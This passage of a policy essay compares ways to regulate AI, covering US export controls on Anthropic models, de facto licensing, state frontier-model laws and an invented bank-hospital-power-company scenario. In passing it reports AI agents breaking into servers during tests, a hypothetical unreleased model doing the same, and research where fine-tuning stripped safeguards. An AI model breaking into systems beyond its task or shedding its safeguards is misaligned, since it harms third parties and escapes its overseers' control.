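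The Congressional Research Service warns that developers may decline to take part, that the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the dangers. The order also selects models only by their hacking abilities, so a model that could help make biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

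Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but never so broadly.

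According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards. The company replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other developers' models had them too. The government gave no public explanation, so outsiders could not easily judge who was right. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

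At the government's request, OpenAI limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

### Whether the government now licenses models

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other developers could hardly treat a government request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation has different politics, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly describes the result as a compulsory licensing system in practice.

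An article in Just Security argues that the president could not create compulsory licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a court has little to review if a company agrees to an informal request, as OpenAI did, so the government can get much of the effect of licensing without having to defend it in court.

"Licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, although two cases in one summer do not show that every later model needed permission. The arrangement lacks much of what makes FDA approval predictable. A drug company knows what kind of evidence it must supply and can challenge a refusal. The administration reportedly finished its framework for AI models in early August but did not publish it. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that it was still unclear which models the framework covered,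 who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on American companies for access to models.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He is mainly concerned that a president could use secret powers to favour political allies, for example by giving one party early access to a model before an election. He wants Congress to hold hearings and write a law that may allow the president to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Such a law would still let the government act quickly while making abuse easier to detect.

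The administration has since added another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the companies keep their promise, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. However, the accord is voluntary, while Illinois can fine a company that does not hire an auditor.

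### Colorado's abandoned law on uses

Colorado tried to regulate how organisations use AI. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required AI developers and the businesses that used their systems to guard against discrimination. An employer using AI to choose job applicants would have had to assess the system's effects, tell applicants about it, and give rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal.

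Colorado's governor signed the law but had doubts about its effect on the industry. More than a hundred companies and organisations hired lobbyists to shape it. Legislators failed to agree on amendments and postponed the law from February to June 2026. In April Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the law violated its right to free speech, and the federal government joined the case against the state. Colorado then repealed the law before it took effect and passed a narrower one, SB 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Akerman.

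Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that laws on uses could burden far more businesses than laws on developers. They examined a similar Texas bill, HB 1709, which defined "decision" so broadly that the term could include the small choices leading up to a decision. A shop that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment because an algorithm determined who saw the advertisement.

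That example is a good objection to the Texas bill, but legislators could avoid the problem by covering only systems that strongly influence the final decision. Colorado's law excluded narrow procedural tasks and exempted some small businesses from its heavier duties. Since the law never took effect, nobody knows whether it would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of women falls outside the frontier laws' definition of catastrophic risk, because it is very unlikely to kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. Existing discrimination laws still apply, but applicants who do not know that AI rejected them may struggle to use those laws. The frontier laws probably survived partly because they bind only a few companies, some of which support them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party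 Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared state rules as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

### Federal override of state AI laws

The Trump administration wants a single national AI policy. In December 2025 the president signed an order that criticised Colorado's law and told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. The list would help show which laws the administration planned to target, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The order could not repeal a state law by itself. The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that, though the Colorado case shows that federal pressure can contribute to a repeal without either.

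In June 2026 a bipartisan group of legislators released a draft bill that would set federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress had not passed any such override by early December. California's law remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to start on 1 January.

Supporters of an override argue that companies should not have to follow a different law in each state. Differences between the frontier laws give this argument some support. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a developer can have 15 days to report an incident in California but only 72 hours to report the same incident in New York. But a developer can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and the laws otherwise share most of their definitions and duties. Complying with three similar laws probably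 costs little for a company with revenue above $500 million.

A federal override of state AI laws could also remove the only binding duties that American law places specifically on frontier developers. When Congress faced a similar choice over chemicals in 2016, it strengthened the EPA in exchange for limits on state laws. An override without strong federal duties would give companies the uniform rules they want but leave the public with less protection.

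The state laws contain a less drastic solution. Illinois will let a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict on incident reports and catastrophic risks, and require independent audits. California and New York have similar provisions without the audit condition. If Congress passed a strong enough law, companies could follow one set of rules in all three states without Congress overriding state law. The June order would not meet Illinois's conditions, because it requires neither incident reports nor audits.

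## Five risks of one model followed through both structures

AI laws differ in so many details that an invented example is the clearest way to compare their structures. Suppose a developer runs a frontier model on its own computers and sells access through an online interface. A bank uses the model to help decide who gets a loan, a hospital uses it to answer patients' questions about their treatment, and a power company uses it to help engineers plan electricity supply. The bank has fine-tuned its version on past loans, while the other two only give the model written instructions.

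Five things go wrong:

- The bank's version rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than others.
- The hospital's assistant tells a patient to take a dangerous dose of a medicine.
- A criminal opens an account with the developer and uses the model to break into the power company's computers.
- The developer's own engineers use an unreleased version to write code, and it breaks into another company's server.
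- An update makes the model occasionally misread decimal points, which causes errors at all three customers.

Under a purely sectoral regime, a bank supervisor, a health regulator and an energy regulator each apply their own laws to firms in their field, and none has power over the developer. Under a purely horizontal regime, one AI regulator enforces one AI law on the developer and its customers, and sector regulators play no part. The AI regulator can order changes to the model but has no specialists in lending, medicine or electricity. The law's duties begin when the model goes on sale.

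The combined regime has both sets of regulators but no arrangements for them to work together. Customers report problems to their sector regulators, and the developer reports to the AI regulator.

| Risk | Regime | Who learns first | Who has a duty | Who can order a change to the model | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased loans | Sectoral | Bank | Bank | Nobody | Capacity, if the bias comes from the original model |
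| Biased loans | Horizontal | Bank | Bank and developer | AI regulator | Capacity: no lending specialists |
| Biased loans | Combined | Bank | Bank and developer | AI regulator | Capacity, if the bank supervisor knows too little about the model |
| Medical advice | Sectoral | Hospital | Hospital | Nobody | Capacity, if an update caused the error |
| Medical advice | Horizontal | Hospital | Hospital and developer | AI regulator | Capacity: no medical specialists |
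| Medical advice | Combined | Hospital | Hospital and developer | AI regulator | Capacity, if the health regulator does not hear about updates |
| Cyberattack | Sectoral | Developer if it monitors use, otherwise power company | Power company | Nobody | Coverage: help from the model |
| Cyberattack | Horizontal | Same | Developer | AI regulator | Coverage: the power company's defences |
| Cyberattack | Combined | Same | Developer and power company | AI regulator | None in principle |
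| Internal use | Sectoral | Developer | Nobody | Nobody | Coverage |
| Internal use | Horizontal | Developer | Nobody before sale | Nobody before sale | Timing |
| Internal use | Combined | Developer | Nobody before sale | Nobody before sale | Timing |
| Shared fault | Sectoral | Each customer sees only its own errors | Each customer | Nobody | Coverage: nobody compares reports |
| Shared fault | Horizontal | Same | Customers and developer | AI regulator | Capacity: no specialists to recognise some errors |
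| Shared fault | Combined | Same | Customers and developer | AI regulator | Coverage: nobody compares reports |

### Loans and medical advice

No sector regulator can order a change to the model, but this matters little for the biased loans, because the bank supervisor can make the bank retrain its version or stop using the model. Only the bank has records of all its decisions, so it can find a pattern that a rejected applicant can only suspect. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex and age, whether or not they use AI.

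Park bases much of his case for regulating by context on risks like this one. The European Commission justified uniform duties for high-risk AI by citing five causes of harm: opacity, complexity, autonomous behaviour, unpredictable adaptation and dependence on data. Park replies that most of these are neither common to all AI nor unique to it. A rejected borrower wants to know why the loan was refused, while a passenger in a driverless car wants safety tests and warnings.

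Park would therefore group AI systems by task and give each group its own aims. AI that allocates loans or jobs should be fair and explainable, machines that act on their own should be safe, and AI that recognises things, such as tumours on a scan, should be accurate and robust and protect privacy. He expects such rules to bring the same benefits as a general law at a lower cost.

A general law can also conflict with sector rules. Park gives the example of an AI rule on fair access to loans that clashes with banking rules designed to balance access against financial stability. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues describe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* how a simple fairness test can backfire. American hiring guidance treats a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the majority's rate as a sign of discrimination. Companies often try to pass this test by removing data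 that correlate with race or sex, even if the data predict performance well. A similar rule for lending could make credit decisions less accurate without making them fairer.

For medical advice, a regulator can set a performance standard, meaning a measurable result the product must achieve. Coglianese and Crum think such standards can work when a general-purpose model has one narrow job. They imagine a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and later lets it answer questions about life-threatening allergies. The old standard doesn't cover this danger, even though the model is the same. Likewise, a health regulator could test the hospital's assistant on doses, but would need new tests if the hospital let it advise suicidal patients.

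The sectoral regime works less well when an error originates outside the hospital. If the assistant gave correct doses on Monday and wrong ones on Tuesday, the developer may have updated the model overnight. The health regulator can make the hospital switch off the assistant, but it cannot make the developer explain what changed.

### The bank as a developer

The bank has also become a developer of sorts, because fine-tuning changed the model. Williams and colleagues point out that neither the bank nor the original developer then has complete information about the model, and that some changes have unexpected effects. They cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data accidentally weakened models' safeguards. In another study, researchers covertly trained GPT-4 through its online interface to follow harmful instructions. Modifications can also make a model more capable.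 In a third study, most of the techniques improved test results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Supervising everyone who modifies a model would be impractical. Hugging Face alone reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Williams and colleagues suggest limiting direct duties to companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards significantly or have another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it.

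This test gives sensible results for two of the customers. The bank would normally have no extra duties, since training on old loans gives it no reason to expect a catastrophic risk and the bank supervisor already deals with discrimination. If the power company trained its version on examples of hacking to test its own defences, it would probably have to register. But the test could miss a hospital that unknowingly weakened the safeguards when it fine-tuned its assistant.

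The original developer is better placed to catch such accidents, and Williams and colleagues would give it the main responsibility. It could test how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards, monitor customers' changes and withdraw access from those whose changes are dangerous. However, if the law bound only the original developer, a regulator might be unable to act against a customer that had made a model dangerous. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbade the developer to do itself.

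### The cyberattack

The energy regulator can require the power company to defend itself, but it has no authority to make the developer refuse a criminal's requests. India's sector regulators have the same limitation. Their rules for possible targets are demanding, but don't cover the model that helps the attacker. The securities regulator requires larger brokers to stage mock attacks and to report incidents within six hours, the same deadline that insurers and telecom companies face. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, none of these regulators has yet addressed AI agents acting inside the firms they supervise.

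Wang and colleagues accept rules on models only for severe, plausible risks that rules on use cannot practically address, and only if the benefits outweigh the costs. The risk of biased loans fails this test because the bank supervisor can regulate the use of the model directly.

The cyberattack comes much closer to passing. Hacking is already a crime, but criminals ignore the law and may live abroad. The harm is also plausible, since two OpenAI models breached the British testing institute's hardest simulated network in 2026. The drawbacks depend on the rule. Checking who gets access to the model's hacking capabilities would probably be better than removing them, because the power company's security staff need a model that can find weaknesses.

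Wang and colleagues also warn that companies can evade rules tied to a technical feature. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one method of altering DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be at least as risky. An AI law that relied only on training compute could push developers towards other ways of making models more capable.

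They suggest that regulators trace each step from a person's intention to the harm and ask which obstacles AI removes. To use a biological weapon, an attacker must design a genome, turn it into a living pathogen, and then grow, test and release it. AI may help with the early steps, but the attacker still needs materials and a laboratory, so controls on these remain useful. Guha and colleagues likewise recommend investigating laboratories that might make dangerous viruses to order.

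A cyberattack faces fewer physical obstacles than a biological attack, and a capable model may help with every step from finding a weakness to taking over the controls. By this reasoning, rules on models should help more against hacking than against biological weapons, although a biological attack could kill far more people. The power company can still add obstacles, for example by keeping its control systems off the internet. The combined regime does best here because the developer can make an attack harder to prepare and the power company can make it harder to carry out.

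Even Park accepts that governments need to define general-purpose models for national security, because they cannot control exports of something they have not defined. Like Wang and colleagues, he is sceptical of rules on models but does not exclude them for the gravest kinds of misuse.

### Harm inside the developer

When the developer's engineers use an unreleased model, a sector regulator has no bank, hospital or power company to supervise. Park wrote in 2024 that harm often arises when people and AI interact rather than during training, and he wanted more evidence before adding rules on models for purposes other than national security. The break-ins by AI agents during tests in July 2026 are the kind of evidence he wanted.

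A horizontal law covers this risk only if its duties begin before the model goes on sale. On one reading of the EU AI Act, they begin only at sale, and adding sector regulators does not help. California's law already covers internal use. For this risk, the start date therefore matters more than whether the regime is horizontal or combined.

Coglianese and Crum propose management-based regulation, which suits internal use well. A developer would have to write a plan for finding and monitoring risks, adopt procedures such as red-teaming, record what it changed, and revise the plan as it learned more. Government inspectors or outside auditors would check both the plan and the company's conduct, and could carry out an emergency audit if a dangerous defect came to light. Like other rules that regulate developers as companies, these duties could apply before a model is released.

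Coglianese and Crum choose this approach partly because the alternatives are weak. Regulators cannot prescribe exactly how to build a model whose abilities surprise even its makers. Performance standards work only if regulators know what the problem is and can measure it. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, and the victim may struggle to prove who caused the harm: the developer, a customer or a user.

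The approach relies heavily on the company's own effort, and Coglianese and Crum warn that this effort may slacken if regulators stop paying attention. A company could also follow a thorough plan that accepted too much risk, as it could under the EU's Code of Practice. A regulator would have to reject inadequate risk limits as well as check that companies follow their own limits.

Auditors may not be independent enough to do this checking. Guha and colleagues found that no American agency was well placed to audit AI and that the private AI auditing industry was at an early stage. They suggest paying auditors from a common fund so that they do not depend on the companies they examine. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies.

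### The fault in all three customers

The misread decimal points cause a different error at each customer. The bank turns down someone whose income appears to be a tenth of its real amount, the hospital's assistant gives ten times the right dose, and the power company's engineers plan for too little demand. Each company may blame a careless employee. If its regulator's reporting system was built for data leaks or power cuts, the company may not have to report the error.

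Rare faults are especially hard for one customer to notice. Suppose the model makes this error once in 100,000 answers and each customer asks it 20,000 questions a month. One customer would see an error about once every five months. A body that collected reports from 1,000 such customers could learn of about 200 errors a month, if the customers recognised and reported them all.

The horizontal regime has an advantage here because every report goes to the same regulator. Its staff might not recognise a bad plan for a power network, but they could notice that many customers had started making mistakes with numbers after the same update. The combined regime could miss this pattern because it sends customers' reports to separate sector regulators. Adding an AI law to existing sector laws is therefore not enough to deal with shared faults.

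Researchers at Stanford University had warned that a model used in many products could become a single point of failure. Park accepts that attackers can exploit a weakness many systems share, but he wants more evidence before applying the argument to bias or safety. The decimal example is invented, so it cannot provide that evidence. But such evidence will be hard to find while nobody compares incidents across fields, so the lack of it is a poor reason not to start comparing them.

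The developer might notice the pattern first, because all three customers can complain to it. Coglianese and Crum propose that developers tell users about known problems and give them a way to report new ones. However, *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) argues that companies have little reason to share their AI failures with outsiders unless the law requires or rewards it. The developer might fix the fault quietly and leave the hospital unaware that it had already given patients the wrong doses.

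### A rule for who leads

Coglianese and Crum compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Airports ban knives from aircraft cabins, licensing rules govern surgeons who use them, and criminal law punishes people who hurt others with them. Coglianese and Crum conclude that no single law or regulator will be enough for AI either.

Guha and colleagues also oppose a single AI super-regulator for the United States, where at least eight agencies already have powers over AI. A new agency might take scarce specialists from the others and would lack their knowledge of fields such as employment and finance. Congress would also have to divide authority between the new agency and the existing ones. These are good reasons to keep sector regulators, but weaker objections to a small agency that supervises only the developers of frontier models.

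Any combined regime needs a rule for which regulator leads, because regulators with overlapping powers may each wait for another to act. A workable rule would give the lead to whoever supervises the company that can fix the problem. The bank supervisor would lead if the bank's fine-tuning caused the bias, and the AI regulator if the original model caused it. The cause may not be known at first, so the regulator that received the first report should lead until it is.

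The lead regulator would also have to consider customers in other fields. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for every customer to comply with a government order. If an order from the AI regulator shut down the model in the example, the hospital and the power company might lose a tool their staff relied on. The AI regulator should consult the other regulators before withdrawing a model, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. Sector regulators could require hospitals and power companies to be able to work without the model.

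Israel's 2023 AI policy proposed a body of experts to guide sector regulators and coordinate their work, according to Park. Such a body could help regulators agree, but it would still need a rule for cases where they disagreed.

### Information from the developer

A sector regulator needs to know which version of a model a product uses, how the developer tested it, what its known limits are and what the latest update changed. It can ask the bank or the hospital, but they may not know. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers number their versions clearly, give customers the information they need to judge the risks of a modification, and warn customers whose changes seem to have made a model more dangerous. They propose these measures as voluntary guidance, but a combined regime would need to make the most important ones compulsory and give regulators the information as well.

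The FDA's idea of a confidential file on a general-purpose model could work beyond medicine. The developer would send one file to the AI regulator and update it with each new version, and sector regulators could consult the parts they needed. Park warns that very detailed documents about a model could help attackers, so access should be limited. A bank supervisor, for example, needs to see tests for bias but not instructions for getting around the model's safeguards.

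Sector regulators should also send their findings back to the AI regulator. If the health regulator found that the model often confused two similar drug names, the AI regulator could ask the developer whether the model also confused other similar names, such as those of bank customers.

### A duty to compare incidents

Comparing reports is harder than collecting them because there is no globally accepted definition of an AI incident. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* gives the example of two public databases, AIID and AIAAIC, which use different definitions. Databases also record incidents in different formats, which makes them hard to merge. Schwab and colleagues found that official reporting deadlines are not comparable either.

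Guha and colleagues recommend pooling reports of harm from AI, as American regulators do for medicines and aviation. They expect this to need much less technical and institutional capacity than licensing or government audits. Sector regulators could keep their own deadlines, provided every report used the same few fields: the model, its version, the date, the task and what went wrong. They would copy any report involving a general-purpose model to the AI regulator, which would have a legal duty to look for patterns and the power to question the developer.

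The common system would have to accept reports of small errors and near misses. A single misread decimal point rarely counts as a serious incident, and the AI regulator would see no pattern in such errors if it received only reports of deaths and blackouts. Companies may hesitate to report minor mistakes if they fear punishment. Schwab and colleagues describe two Indian documents that try to reduce this fear. Under one, reports to a planned national database of AI incidents would carry no threat of penalty. The other, a set of recommendations for the financial sector, calls for tolerance towards firms that report promptly and in good faith.

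Such protection should cover reporting but not the harm itself. Otherwise, a developer could escape responsibility for a reckless release by being the first to report it. With that limit, the bank, the hospital and the power company could each report a minor error safely. If all three reports concerned the same version of the model and came from the same week, the AI regulator would have good reason to ask the developer what it had changed.
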